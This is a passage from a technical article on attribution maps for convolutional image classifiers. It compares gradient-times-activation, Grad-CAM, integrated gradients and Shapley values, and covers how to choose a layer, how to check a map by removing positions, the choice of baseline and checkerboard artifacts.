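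They used the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on VOC. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the boxes around objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class appears. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that always points to the centre scores 69.6% on all images, but only 42.4% on the difficult subset.

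The table gives accuracies in per cent for the best single layer and the best weighted combination of layers.

| Network and images | Product, best layer | Product, best combination | Grad-CAM, best layer | Grad-CAM, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all | 90.2 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ResNet-50, difficult | 81.9 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| VGG16, all | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
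| VGG16, difficult | 74.5 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 67.8 |

Among single layers, the product did best at the last stage of ResNet-50 and at the last ReLU layer of VGG16's convolutional part. Late layers aren't best for every method, since the plain gradient did best at a much earlier stage of ResNet-50.

Grad-CAM did badly at layers other than the last convolutional one. At most layers of ResNet-50, it scored below the method that always points to the centre, because averaging the gradients across positions discards the differences that early layers depend on. Adding earlier layers lowered its accuracy on VGG16 by six points for the same reason.

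These figures are limited evidence about contributions. At the last stage of ResNet-50, the product and Grad-CAM give essentially the same map, so their scores are nearly equal, as expected. In VGG16 the two formulas differ, but the scores are still within 0.5 points of each other. The test uses only the location of the highest point, so a change in method that can reorder the other positions barely affects the score.

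Draelos and Carin stress a deeper problem. A network may recognise a boat partly by the water, and a correct map would then highlight the water and score lower. Their own results illustrate this. In networks where gradient times activation is provably exact, Grad-CAM's less accurate maps matched the outlines of objects slightly better. They measured the overlap between each thresholded map and the object as the shared area divided by the combined area. On their ResNet-34 variant, the exact maps averaged 29.1% and Grad-CAM averaged 31.8%. On the DenseNet-121 variant, the averages were 28.9% and 29.4%.

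The Pointing Game is good evidence about which layers help locate an object, but only indirect evidence about which layer gives the most accurate position scores.

### Combining layers

To combine layers, Rebuffi and colleagues enlarged the maps to the same size and either took a weighted average or raised each map to the power of its weight and multiplied the results. They tried four sets of weights: equal weights, weights that grew steadily with depth, the accuracy of the linear classifier trained on each layer, and the "spread" of each layer's average activations across images. Each row of the table shows the best of these eight combinations.

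Picking the winner on the test images inflates the combinations' scores, although the best single layer has the same advantage. Using one combination method throughout gives a fairer comparison. Multiplying the maps with accuracy as the weight improved on the best single layer in all four rows, by 0.9, 1.8, 0.4 and 2.9 points. The gains are small on the full set and more convincing on the difficult set, where finer detail should help most with small objects. Weights that increased with depth also helped in every row, and they need no extra training.

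Weighting layers by spread is unreliable. It worked well on ResNet-50 but lowered performance by between 2.9 and 7.2 points on VGG16. The spread depends on the absolute size of the activations, which is arbitrary in a ReLU network. In VGG16, the spread fell in the last two layers, where the maps were most useful.

Multiplication probably works because a point must score well in several maps to score well in the result. The late map limits the highlighted area to the right object, and the earlier ones sharpen it. But the resulting values are no longer contributions to the class score. Negative scores must be removed before multiplying, because a fractional power of a negative number isn't real in general, and the values in the product needn't sum to any meaningful total. A weighted average of signed maps can remain in units of class score, provided the maps aren't rescaled separately and enlarging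 them preserves their totals.

Combining layers has since become common. *Combi-CAM* (2026), a paper on photo geolocation, describes Grad-CAM as typically a last-layer method and lists newer methods that also use shallower layers. LayerCAM, for example, takes the maximum of maps from several stages. Eshghi and colleagues note the same shift in their review and mention SSG-CAM, which selects and merges layers with an evolutionary search. The search replaces the manual choice of layers, but it takes more computation, and its objective determines the map.

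### Results on other networks

Rao and colleagues came closest to a repeat, testing seven networks: VGG11, VGG19, ResNet-18, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. They replaced the VOC test with a 2 × 2 grid of photographs of different classes, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then measured the share of a map's positive total that fell on the right photograph. A uniform map would score 25%.

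Gradient times activation improved steadily from the input to the final layer in all seven networks. Grad-CAM performed poorly except near the final layer, where the two methods were comparable. This agrees with the 2020 results and extends them to every depth. However, a low score on the grid test doesn't always mean the map is wrong. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of one as evidence for the other, and a map that correctly shows this scores lower.

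All seven designs date from 2017 or earlier. Domeniconi and colleagues tested two newer ones, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny (a transformer), along with ResNet-18 and VGG11. Their method, RefineCAM, multiplies fine early maps by coarse late ones, much like the combinations above, and they report that it consistently beats existing methods. They devised the measure themselves, and part of it rewards maps that highlight little of the image, which may favour a sharpened map regardless of its accuracy. Their comparison of CAM methods didn't include unclipped gradient times activation at hidden layers, although they did test gradient times input on pixels. Neither study reruns the VOC comparison on ConvNeXt, so the figures of 90.2 and 86.4 are evidence only about two older networks.

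### A rule for choosing

A sensible default is the latest layer whose grid is fine enough to separate the things the question is about. A 7 × 7 grid is usually enough to tell whether a network used the dog or the sofa, and an earlier layer would add noise for no benefit. In a ResNet, the scores at that layer also add up to $S - b$, so it is the obvious choice for questions about amounts. In a VGG16, the scores aren't guaranteed to add up to $S - b$ at any convolutional layer, so the last one is still the place to start, but the bias remainder should appear next to the map.

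A question about small details needs an earlier layer. It helps to move back one stage at a time and keep the late map for comparison. If the aim is only to find a small object, a weighted product of layers is probably better than any single layer, as long as nobody reads its values as contributions.

Sometimes the question determines the layer. Finding out whether a detected floppy ear mattered means using the layer whose channels detect floppy ears. A comparison of two attribution methods should use the same layer for both, because Rao and colleagues found that apparent differences between some methods nearly vanished when they compared them at the same layer.

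Whatever the question, it is best to choose the layer before looking at the maps. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a classifier that detects tumours in X-rays using a small cross at the bottom of the image. A map that correctly highlighted the cross would look wrong to most people, and someone who tried several layers and kept the most plausible map might well discard it.

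## Comparing the score with the effect of removing a position

A position score estimates how far the class score would fall if every channel at that position were set to zero. The actual fall is easy to measure by setting those channels to zero in the chosen layer's saved activations, rerunning the later layers, and subtracting the new class score from the original.

```
function removal_effect(later_layers, A, positions, baseline = 0):
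    B = copy(A)
    B[positions, all channels] = baseline
    return later_layers(A) - later_layers(B)    # positive if S fell
```

The effect of removing a position has the same units and sign as $P_{ij}$, so the two grids are directly comparable. If the layer leads directly to a single fully connected layer, they should agree to within rounding error. At other layers they will usually differ, and a larger difference indicates a less trustworthy map. The position has to be removed from every path out of the layer, including any skip connection, because otherwise its original activations still reach later layers.

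A 7 × 7 grid needs 49 runs of the later layers, which usually fit in one batch, while a 56 × 56 grid needs 3,136. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for attribution in general: removal takes more computation as the number of features grows, while a gradient takes one or a few passes regardless of that number. On the coarse late grids that most people use, the check takes little enough computation to run every time.

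Zeroing a cell does not delete that part of the photograph. Neighbouring cells depend on overlapping areas of the image, so much of what the cell detected may still be present next door, and the measured effect can be small for that reason alone. (Removing pixels from the image is a separate test, which people mostly use to benchmark maps.)

### Where the gap comes from

Expanding $S$ around the actual activations shows what the position score leaves out:

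$$S(a) - S(a \text{ without } (i,j)) = P_{ij} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\sum_l \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial a_{ijk}\,\partial a_{ijl}}\,a_{ijk}\,a_{ijl} + \dots$$

The terms with $k = l$ describe the curvature of a channel's own effect as its activation shrinks. The terms with $k \neq l$ are interactions, in which the effect of one channel depends on the value of another.

Deng and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for network inputs in 2020. The effect of removing a single input equals its first-order term, which is gradient times input, plus its own higher-order terms. The effect of removing a patch of inputs also includes the interactions among those inputs. A position with 512 channels is like a patch, so the effect of removing it includes interactions among all 512 channels, which the position score omits. Interactions with other positions don't appear as separate terms because those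 positions keep their actual values, which already influence the gradient.

Their experiments suggest that the effect of removing a larger group is harder to approximate. For two small sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits, they estimated removal effects from the first-order and second-order terms alone and compared the estimates with the effects of actual removal. In the fully connected network, the average discrepancy was 0.05% for single pixels and 2.00% for 4 × 4 patches. In the convolutional network, which had three convolutional layers, the discrepancies were 13.17% and 35.93%, so the estimates were poor even with the second-order term included.

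In a network of ReLUs and max pooling, the gap between the score and the effect of removing a position comes entirely from ReLUs that switch on or off and pooling windows whose maximum moves to a different input. Even one ReLU can produce a large gap.

### When two positions share an effect

Suppose that the network needs evidence from two positions together:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_p + a_q - 3), \qquad a_p = a_q = 2$$

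The class score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so each position score is 2. But setting $a_p$ to zero gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, which lowers the class score by only 1. As $a_p$ falls from 2 to 1, the class score falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU then outputs zero, so lowering $a_p$ further has no effect. The position score is too large because it extends the initial slope to $a_p = 0$.

Removing either position alone lowers the class score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by only 1. Each removal effect is correct for its own position, but the two add up to 2, so they can't both be shares of the class score.

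Now suppose that either position is enough:

$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_p - a_q), \qquad a_p = a_q = 1$$

The class score $S$ is again 1. The input to the ReLU is −1, so both gradients and both position scores are zero. Setting only $a_p$ or only $a_q$ to zero raises the input to 0, but the ReLU still outputs 0 and $S$ stays at 1. Removing positions one at a time would therefore show perfect agreement between the scores and the measured effects, which are all zero, even though removing both positions lowers $S$ from 1 to 0.

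The gradient vanishes here because of *saturation*, meaning that the output has levelled off and more or slightly less evidence doesn't change it. Removing a single position can still reveal its effect despite saturation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A-FMI*, give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\alpha + 1) + 2)$ at $\alpha = 2$, where the gradient is zero but setting $\alpha$ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1. A single removal fails to reveal the effect when a second position can supply the same evidence, which seems likely for a dog with two visible ears, or for one ear that spreads over neighbouring cells.

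Removing groups of positions can address this, but even a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples. It is more practical to remove blocks of adjacent cells, or all the cells on one object, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. The positions can replace one another if the joint effect is larger than the sum, as in the second example, and depend on one another if it is smaller, as in the first.

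Deng and colleagues analysed this double counting in 2023 by expanding the network's output around the baseline instead of the actual input. Their example is a classifier whose score for "study room" is

$$3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three present, the score is 5. Removing the book costs 5, removing the desk costs 2 and removing the lamp costs 2, for a total of 9. The interaction is worth 2, and single removals charge it in full to each of the three objects.

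Gradient times input gives the same 5, 2 and 2, since the function is linear in each variable separately. The map can therefore agree perfectly with single removals even when its scores add up to nearly twice the class score. The 2023 paper classes gradient times input as a method that leaves interactions out. That is true of the linear model the paper substitutes for the network, but the gradient at the actual input does include interactions.

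The network's response to a removal also may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. A cell of zeros in the middle of a textured grid has sharp edges that few photographs would produce, and later filters may respond to them. The measured effect is real, but part of it may come from these edges rather than from the loss of the original activations.

### What zero stands for

The position score and the removal check use the same baseline, so they share its limitations. If the baseline is zero, which after a ReLU means the feature detector is inactive, neither method gives a position credit for lacking a feature.

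Deng and colleagues point out a related bias, which is that values far from the baseline tend to get larger scores than values near it. When they used a black image as the baseline for a photograph of a corgi, integrated gradients assigned much larger scores to the white areas than to the black ones. This is hard to justify for pixels, because black fur is as much a part of the dog as white fur. It is easier to justify in a ReLU layer, where a larger activation means a stronger match to the feature being detected.

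With any other baseline $b_{ijk}$, the score becomes

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\,(a_{ijk} - b_{ijk})$$

and removal means setting the activations to $b_{ijk}$. A common alternative is each channel's mean over many images. In the earlier case of $S = 5 - 2a_r$ with $a_r = 0$, suppose that the channel's mean is 3. The score of $r$ is then $-2 \times (0 - 3) = 6$ instead of 0, because the class score is 6 higher than it would have been with an average amount of the feature. A mean baseline is useful for asking why this image scored differently from a typical one.

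But a channel's mean activation may not be a typical value. If a channel has an activation of 0 in nine images out of ten and 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1, a value that occurs in none of the images. Setting hundreds of channels to their means makes them all slightly active at once, which may be less like the later layers' usual input than setting them all to zero.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between hidden layers, discusses both zero and the mean as baselines without choosing between them. It objects to the mean because feeding one layer's mean activations into the next layer does not generally produce that layer's mean activations, so contributions traced through several layers no longer add up. Zero can have the same problem, since sigmoid units do not output zero when their inputs are zero.

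A third possibility is to run a reference image, such as a black one, through the network and use its activations. The network can produce these activations, though the choice of image is still arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues use this method at the last convolutional layer. They report that their maps, unlike those from two pixel-level methods, changed little between black, white and random references, but their evidence is a visual comparison of examples.

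Zero has no special meaning in layers whose units can be negative. ConvNeXt, for example, has no ReLU on its last grid, so activations there can have either sign. A negative activation with a negative gradient gives a positive product, and setting that activation to zero to "remove" it raises its value. Directly after batch normalisation and before the ReLU, zero may be close to the channel's average value, depending on the learned shift. A zero baseline therefore needs justification in these layers, and the mean or a reference image may be a better choice.

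The constant-shift result of Kindermans and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the baseline should shift with the activation. If an activation of 8 has a gradient of 0.5, their product is 4. Adding 10 to the activation for every image, and adjusting the next layer's bias to cancel the shift, raises the product to 9. If the baseline also moves from 0 to 10, the score stays at 4 because the activation is still 8 above the baseline.

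A baseline defined only as "zero" can mean different things in two networks that behave identically, so it is safer to define the baseline by what it represents, such as "the detector is inactive" or "the response to a black image", and then compute its value for each network.

### Integrated gradients and other corrections

*Integrated gradients* replaces the gradient at the actual activations with its average along a path from the baseline. With a zero baseline in the hidden layer, the score of a position is

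$$\sum_k a_{ijk}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}(ta)\,dt$$

This looks like the exact formula for removal given earlier, but here the factor $t$ scales the whole layer, so all positions grow together from zero. The scores add up to $S(a) - S(0)$, the actual class score minus the class score when all the layer's activations are zero.

In the example where either position is enough, the two activations sum to $2t$ along the path. The gradient is 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5 and each position scores 0.5. In the example where both positions are necessary, the ReLU is on only when $4t > 3$, so the average gradient is 0.25. Each activation is 2, so each position again scores 0.5. In both examples, the two positions' scores add up to the class score of 1.

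In a ReLU network with no biases after the chosen layer, integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times activation exactly, however many layers follow. Scaling all the activations scales the class score by the same factor, so the gradient is the same at every point on the path. The correction changes the map only if later biases, or other parts that don't preserve scaling, make the gradient vary along the path. In the earlier example of $S = \max(a_p, a_q)$ with activations of 5 and 4.9, integrated gradients also gives scores of 5 and 0.

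*Shapley values* handle that case because they average the effect of removing a position over every order of removal. Removing $p$ lowers the output by 0.1 if it is removed first and by 5 if it is removed last, so its Shapley value is 2.55. The value for $q$ is 2.45. The table compares the methods on four small functions. Each cell gives the value for $p$, then the value for $q$.

| Class score and activations | Product | Single removals | Second-order, interactions split | Integrated gradients | Shapley |
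|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_p + a_q - 3)$ at 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_p - a_q)$ at 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\max(a_p, a_q)$ at 5, 4.9 | 5, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 2.55, 2.45 |
| $a_p a_q$ at 2, 3 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Is a total that adds up worth having? Apollo Research treats it as one of four standard requirements, along with giving the same answer for networks that compute the same function, giving zero to anything the output doesn't depend on, and respecting weighted sums. These leave a family of methods that integrate along some path. The post adds that a method should behave sensibly when someone describes the layer in rotated coordinates, and it sketches a proof that only the straight path then qualifies. (A position score is already safe from changes of coordinates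 among the channels at one position, because a linear change affects the gradient and the activation in opposite ways and leaves the sum of their products the same.)

A commenter on the post rejected the adding-up requirement and doubted that any sensible method could meet it. Another replied that scores without such a bound hardly count as attributions. The examples partly support both. When both positions are necessary, removing position $p$ lowers the class score by 1, so 0.5 is wrong as a measure of that loss. But 0.5 each is the only symmetrical way to divide the class score between the two positions.

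*Conductance* starts the path in the image instead of the hidden layer. The image fades in from a baseline image, the hidden activations change along with it, and each hidden unit gets the part of the change in $S$ that passes through it:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_{ijk}}\,\frac{d a_{ijk}}{dt}\,dt$$

Summing over channels gives a score for each position. The activations on this path all come from actual inputs, though faded ones, while the straight path in the hidden layer may pass through states that no image produces. However, every step has to run the whole network rather than only its later layers, and the result depends on the choice of baseline image.

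Second-order methods, such as ShapleyCAM, add the curvature terms. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, then the score $P_{ij} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k a_{ijk}(Ha)_{ijk}$ splits each pairwise interaction equally between the two activations involved. Software can compute $Ha$ with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient, without storing $H$. In Deng and colleagues' digit experiments, second-order terms reduced a measure of error from 0.48 to 0.27 for a convolutional network with sigmoid units, and from 0.84 to 0.75 for one with smoothed ReLUs.

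However, for the class score of an ordinary ReLU network, $H$ is zero, so the correction is also zero, as in the first three rows of the table. Second-order terms help only if a function after the chosen layer is smooth and curved, such as a GELU or a softmax included in the scalar.

Zhang and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, with one extra forward pass and one modified backward pass. For each later ReLU, they replace the gradient with the slope of the straight line between its reference value and its actual value. In the example where either position is enough, the ReLU's input moves from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5 and each position would score 0.5. Their final map averages the slopes over each channel, as Grad-CAM does, so the division among positions is no longer exact. They test the method on VGG19 and ResNet-50, but in ResNet-50 only pooling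 and one linear layer follow the last grid, so there is no saturation after it to correct.

The best method depends on the size of the grid. If a gradient takes four or five times as much compute as a forward pass, integrated gradients with 50 steps takes the equivalent of 200 to 250 forward passes. On a 7 × 7 grid, removing each position once takes 49 forward passes, and one random removal order for a Shapley estimate takes about another 49. On a 56 × 56 grid, integrated gradients takes far less compute than 3,136 removals. Computing an exact Shapley value is infeasible on either grid because the number of subsets doubles with each added position.

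Researchers who study language models often combine methods that need little compute with methods that need more. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring every component of a model with a first-order estimate, using a separate score to flag unreliable estimates, and computing a second-order correction only for those. The equivalent for a convolutional map is to score every position with the product, then remove only the positions that matter to the conclusion, singly and together.

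### Agreement with removal in real networks

Most of the measurements come from pruning, the deletion of whole channels. In the 2016 comparison described earlier, Molchanov and colleagues also reported the correlation between the product and the effect of removal by layer for VGG-16 on the bird photographs. It was 0.95 in the first convolutional layer, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and was 0.77 in the thirteenth and last. The estimate was best at the layer with the most nonlinear computation after it, which is not what one would expect from the Taylor argument. Perhaps the channels of the first layer differ so much in importance that even a rough estimate can rank them.

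Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, repeated the comparison on deeper networks. They removed channels one at a time, measured the change in the loss on a few thousand ImageNet images, and compared it with several estimates. One estimate was the 2016 product at the layers' outputs. For another, they placed a gate that multiplies by one after each batch normalisation and squared the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. That gradient is the sum of gradient times activation over the whole channel. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the measured change in loss.

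| Network | 2016 product, within layers | 2016 product, across layers | Gate, within layers | Gate, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.586 | 0.287 | 0.870 | 0.965 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.699 | 0.472 | 0.849 | 0.932 |

The paper's main claim of more than 93% agreement refers to the last column. A map compares positions within one layer, so the within-layer figures are the relevant ones, and they are lower for all three networks.

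Both estimates use gradient times activation, but they combine images differently. A smaller experiment suggests that the large difference between the estimates comes mainly from the location of the gate. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the correlation for the first convolution of each block was 0.955 when the gate was placed after the following batch normalisation and 0.275 when it was placed before it.

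A likely reason is that batch normalisation during training divides each channel by its spread over the batch. Multiplying the channel by a constant then has no effect, so the gate's gradient over the batch is close to zero however much the channel contributes. Computing the gradient separately for each image raised the correlation to 0.642, which fits this explanation. In evaluation mode the normalisation is a fixed linear step, and the problem is instead the baseline, because a channel that is zero before the step is generally not zero after it. For a map, it is better to use the activations after both the normalisation and the ReLU.

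Second-order terms helped slightly in the same ResNet-18, raising the correlation across all layers from 0.924 to 0.957 when the gate was after the normalisation. The 2019 study didn't use them on ImageNet because the computation needed too much memory. They also don't replace the first-order term. Optimal Brain Damage, an older pruning method, uses only second derivatives, on the assumption that training has brought the gradient to zero. However, *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that gradients in trained convolutional networks are rarely zero and that including the first-order term improves the results significantly. Pruning researchers still use the first-order estimate widely, according to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), whose only criticism is the time and memory that gradients take in large models.

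Pruning also provides evidence about interactions between channels. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 channels from ResNet-101 in one step and then retrained it, the error was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they removed channels gradually and recalculated the scores as they went. The scores evidently changed as other channels were removed. In the 2016 study, Molchanov and colleagues found some channels whose individual removal lowered the loss. Choosing which channels to remove by this signed effect gave a less accurate network than choosing those with the smallest effect in either direction, so the individual reductions in loss did not simply sum when the channels were removed together.

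Like the 2016 correlations, all of these figures are for channels and a loss averaged over many images. In a map of a single image, errors that would cancel out over thousands of images can remain in full.

Work on language models shows which errors to look for in the position score. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one from a different input and measures the change in output. *Attribution patching* estimates this change as the gradient times the difference between the two activations, which is the position score with the other input's activation as its baseline. Kramár and colleagues found in *AtP* (2024) that attribution patching outperformed the other approximations they tested but produced two kinds of false negative, in which an important component gets a score near zero.

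One kind of failure comes from saturated attention. The model uses a softmax to decide how much each word draws on the others. When one weight is close to 1, the gradient nearly vanishes, although a large change could redirect the attention completely. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. The other kind arises when a component has large positive and negative effects that cancel in the estimate, so that a small error in either effect matters a lot. To fix this, they randomly switch off parts of the backward pass so that the two effects don't always cancel.

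Convolutional networks have no attention softmax, but they have counterparts to both kinds of error. The example where either position is enough is a case of saturation, and a position whose products cancel scores 0 however large the effect of removing it. A false negative is harder to notice than a false positive because people rarely remove a position that looks unimportant.

Kramár and colleagues' diagnostic is useful for this reason. They set aside the components with high estimates, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effects. To check a map this way, someone could remove random halves of its low-scoring positions. If the class score falls by much more than their scores predict, the scores underestimate the positions' combined effect. In the example where either position is enough, a random subset reveals the effect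 only if it contains both positions, so the diagnostic needs many draws, or some draws that remove nearly all the low-scoring positions.

### Path dependence in late layers

When positions interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others have already been removed. If two positions are both necessary for an output of 1, removing the first lowers the output by 1 and removing the second has no further effect. If either is enough, the output falls only when the second is removed. Attribution is *path-dependent* in such cases, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises the worry that this could undermine the whole idea of attribution. Olah and colleagues answer that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the mapping is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they say that in their experience attribution from the output to high-level features is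 much more consistent than attribution to the input, and that path dependence is not a dominating concern.

They give no measurements for the second part. It is true in the limiting case of a linear final step, which has no path dependence, and fewer nonlinear steps plausibly leave less room for interactions. The VGG-16 correlations only partly support it, since agreement with removal improves from the eighth layer to the last but is highest at the start of the network. However, those correlations come from removing one position at a time, and the effect of a single removal can agree with the gradient-times-activation product even when path dependence is severe, as it does for $a_p a_q$.

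Agreement between scoring methods also doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If a bias-free ReLU network follows the layer, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and gradient times activation give identical scores, but both can still assign 5 and 0 to two positions that are almost interchangeable. A direct test is to remove the highest-scoring positions in a map in several random orders and record how much each position's effect depends on the order.

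## Noise and grid patterns in the gradient

A map computed before a pooling layer or a strided convolution often shows a regular grid of strong and weak cells, or speckle that rearranges when the image barely changes. Both can appear even where the activations vary smoothly, because they come from the gradient. The software has usually computed the gradient correctly, but the gradient depends on details of the later layers that have little to do with the image.

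### Why strides leave a checkerboard

The *stride* of a layer is the number of positions its window moves between one output and the next. In one dimension, take seven positions and an average-pooling layer with windows of width 3 and a stride of 2. The windows cover positions 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so positions 3 and 5 each lie in two windows and the others lie in one. If every activation is 6 and the class score is the sum of the three averages, the position scores are

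$$2,\ 2,\ 4,\ 2,\ 4,\ 2,\ 2$$

The map has stripes even though the activations are identical everywhere. In two dimensions, the window counts for rows and columns multiply, so a position can lie in one, two or four windows. Max pooling has the same imbalance on average, because a position in two windows has two chances to be the largest value in a window.

These scores are correct because the function is linear, so zeroing position 3 would lower the class score by 4. The stripes result from how the network processes its grid, and they are misleading only if interpreted as features of the image.

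A convolution of width 1 and stride 2 has a stronger effect, because it reads only every second position along each axis and the skipped positions get no gradient through it. In the original ResNet-50, wherever the grid shrinks between stages, both the main route and the shortcut begin with such a convolution. Only 49 of the 196 positions in the last 14 × 14 grid can therefore have a nonzero score, the same number as there are positions in the 7 × 7 grid that follows. A common later version moves the stride on the main route to a 3 × 3 convolution, which reaches every position, though unevenly, so two model files labelled "ResNet-50" can give quite different maps at that layer.

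Windows cover all positions equally if their width is a multiple of the stride, as in VGG's 2 × 2 pooling with a stride of 2. Even then, the weights of a strided convolution can produce stripes. With a stride of 2, for example, weights of 3 and 1 give gradients of 3, 1, 3, 1 along the row. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same arithmetic for networks that generate images. Those networks enlarge a grid with the same operation that carries a gradient back through a strided convolution.

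### Near ties in max pooling

Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. In the earlier example of a maximum over activations of 5 and 4.9, the position scores were 5 and 0. If a tiny change in the image raises the second activation to 5.1, the scores become 0 and 5.1. The class score changes by 0.1, while about 5 units of position score move to the neighbouring cell.

Summing over channels reduces the effect because the winners differ between channels. Suppose 100 channels have near ties between the same two positions, each winner contributes a product of 5, and the ties fall randomly. Each position then scores about 250, give or take 25. But if half the channels raise the class score and half lower it, each position scores about 0, still give or take 25. The scores are therefore least reliable at positions where large products cancel.

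The jumps stay inside the pooling windows. If the windows don't overlap, the position scores within each one add up exactly to the score of the corresponding position after pooling. The finer map therefore differs from the coarser one only in how it distributes each score within its window. Adding up the scores in each window removes the noise, but it also removes the finer grid that was the reason for choosing the earlier layer.

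### Sharing the pooling gradient

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet's strided max pooling made its gradients noisy and checkered. For their spatial maps, Olah and colleagues shared each pooling gradient among the inputs in proportion to activation and cancelled the checkerboard pattern. The article describes both fixes in words, without a formula. The examples in the Lucid notebook don't use a substitute gradient rule, so the Labrador and tiger cat scores quoted earlier come from the ordinary winner-takes-all gradient.

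Sharing in exact proportion gives an input $a_r$ the fraction $a_r / \sum a$ of the gradient. For activations of 5.0 and 4.9, the fractions are 0.505 and 0.495, and the scores are 2.53 and 2.43. Their total is

$$\frac{5.0^2 + 4.9^2}{5.0 + 4.9} = 4.95$$

instead of 5. The map now explains a slightly altered network, in which pooling outputs an average weighted towards the larger activations. The sum check fails by the same amount.

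A post on a forum for users of the PyTorch library, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, contains a version adapted from older TensorFlow code. It replaces the maximum, for the purpose of the gradient, with

$$\frac{\mathrm{avg}(a^2)}{0.01 + \mathrm{avg}(|a|)}$$

where both averages run over the window. A comment in the code describes the gradient as proportional to the activation, but differentiating the formula gives something else. An input gets a negative gradient if its activation is less than about half the weighted average, because raising a small activation pulls that average down. The poster also found the code slow and prone to running out of memory.

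The table compares the rules on two windows, along with the Shapley values.

| Activations | Max pooling | Proportional sharing | Forum formula | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.9 | 5, 0 | 2.53, 2.43 | 2.55, 2.40 | 2.55, 2.45 |
| 5, 1 | 5, 0 | 4.17, 0.17 | 4.72, −0.39 | 4.5, 0.5 |

When the two activations are nearly equal, both repairs nearly match the Shapley values. With activations of 5 and 1, the forum formula gives the weaker position a negative score, even though that position never lowered the class score in the real network.

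Proportional sharing loses much more of the total score when windows are larger. GoogLeNet pools over 3 × 3 windows between its stages. If one activation is 4 and the other eight are 1, proportional sharing gives the strongest position 1.33 and the whole window 2, half of what max pooling passed on. The Shapley value of the strongest position is 3.11. Proportional sharing therefore works well where several positions detect a feature about equally, but it removes real signal where one position clearly detects it best. It is safer to use it for display and to base any statement about amounts on the unmodified scores.

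### Cancelling the grid

Replacing each score with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's score cancels a checkerboard with a period of two cells. Away from the edges, the striped row above becomes 3, 3, 3. The same filter turns an isolated score of 8 into 2, 4, 2, so it also blurs a genuine detection that occupies a single cell.

Another option is to change the network. MosaicML's *BlurPool*, the documentation for a technique Richard Zhang published in 2019, describes adding a blur before a max-pooling or strided layer, which thins out the grid. If the blur uses the weights just given and the network then keeps every second value, a kept position passes on half its activation through its own output, and a skipped position passes on a quarter through each of two outputs. Every position gets a gradient of 0.5, so the stripes disappear.

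The resulting map explains the network that made the prediction, which is an advantage over altering the gradient afterwards. MosaicML also reports higher accuracy at nearly the same speed. But adding the blur to an existing classifier changes its outputs, so it suits people who are about to train one. The blur also doesn't resolve near ties, because max pooling still selects one activation in each window.

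### Noise that grows with depth

Even without pooling, a gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and stacking layers can multiply the number of pieces. Two ReLUs are enough to compute

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Applying $T$ ten times gives a zigzag with 1,024 pieces, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. Moving $x$ by about a thousandth reverses the gradient. At $x = 0.7$ the product of gradient and input is about 717 in size, although the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1 and setting $x$ to zero can change it by at most 1.

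Ordinary classifiers are unlikely to be this extreme, but Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017). In plain feedforward networks, the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. It falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections. Their theory concerns randomly initialised networks, so it doesn't establish how much noise a trained classifier's map contains.

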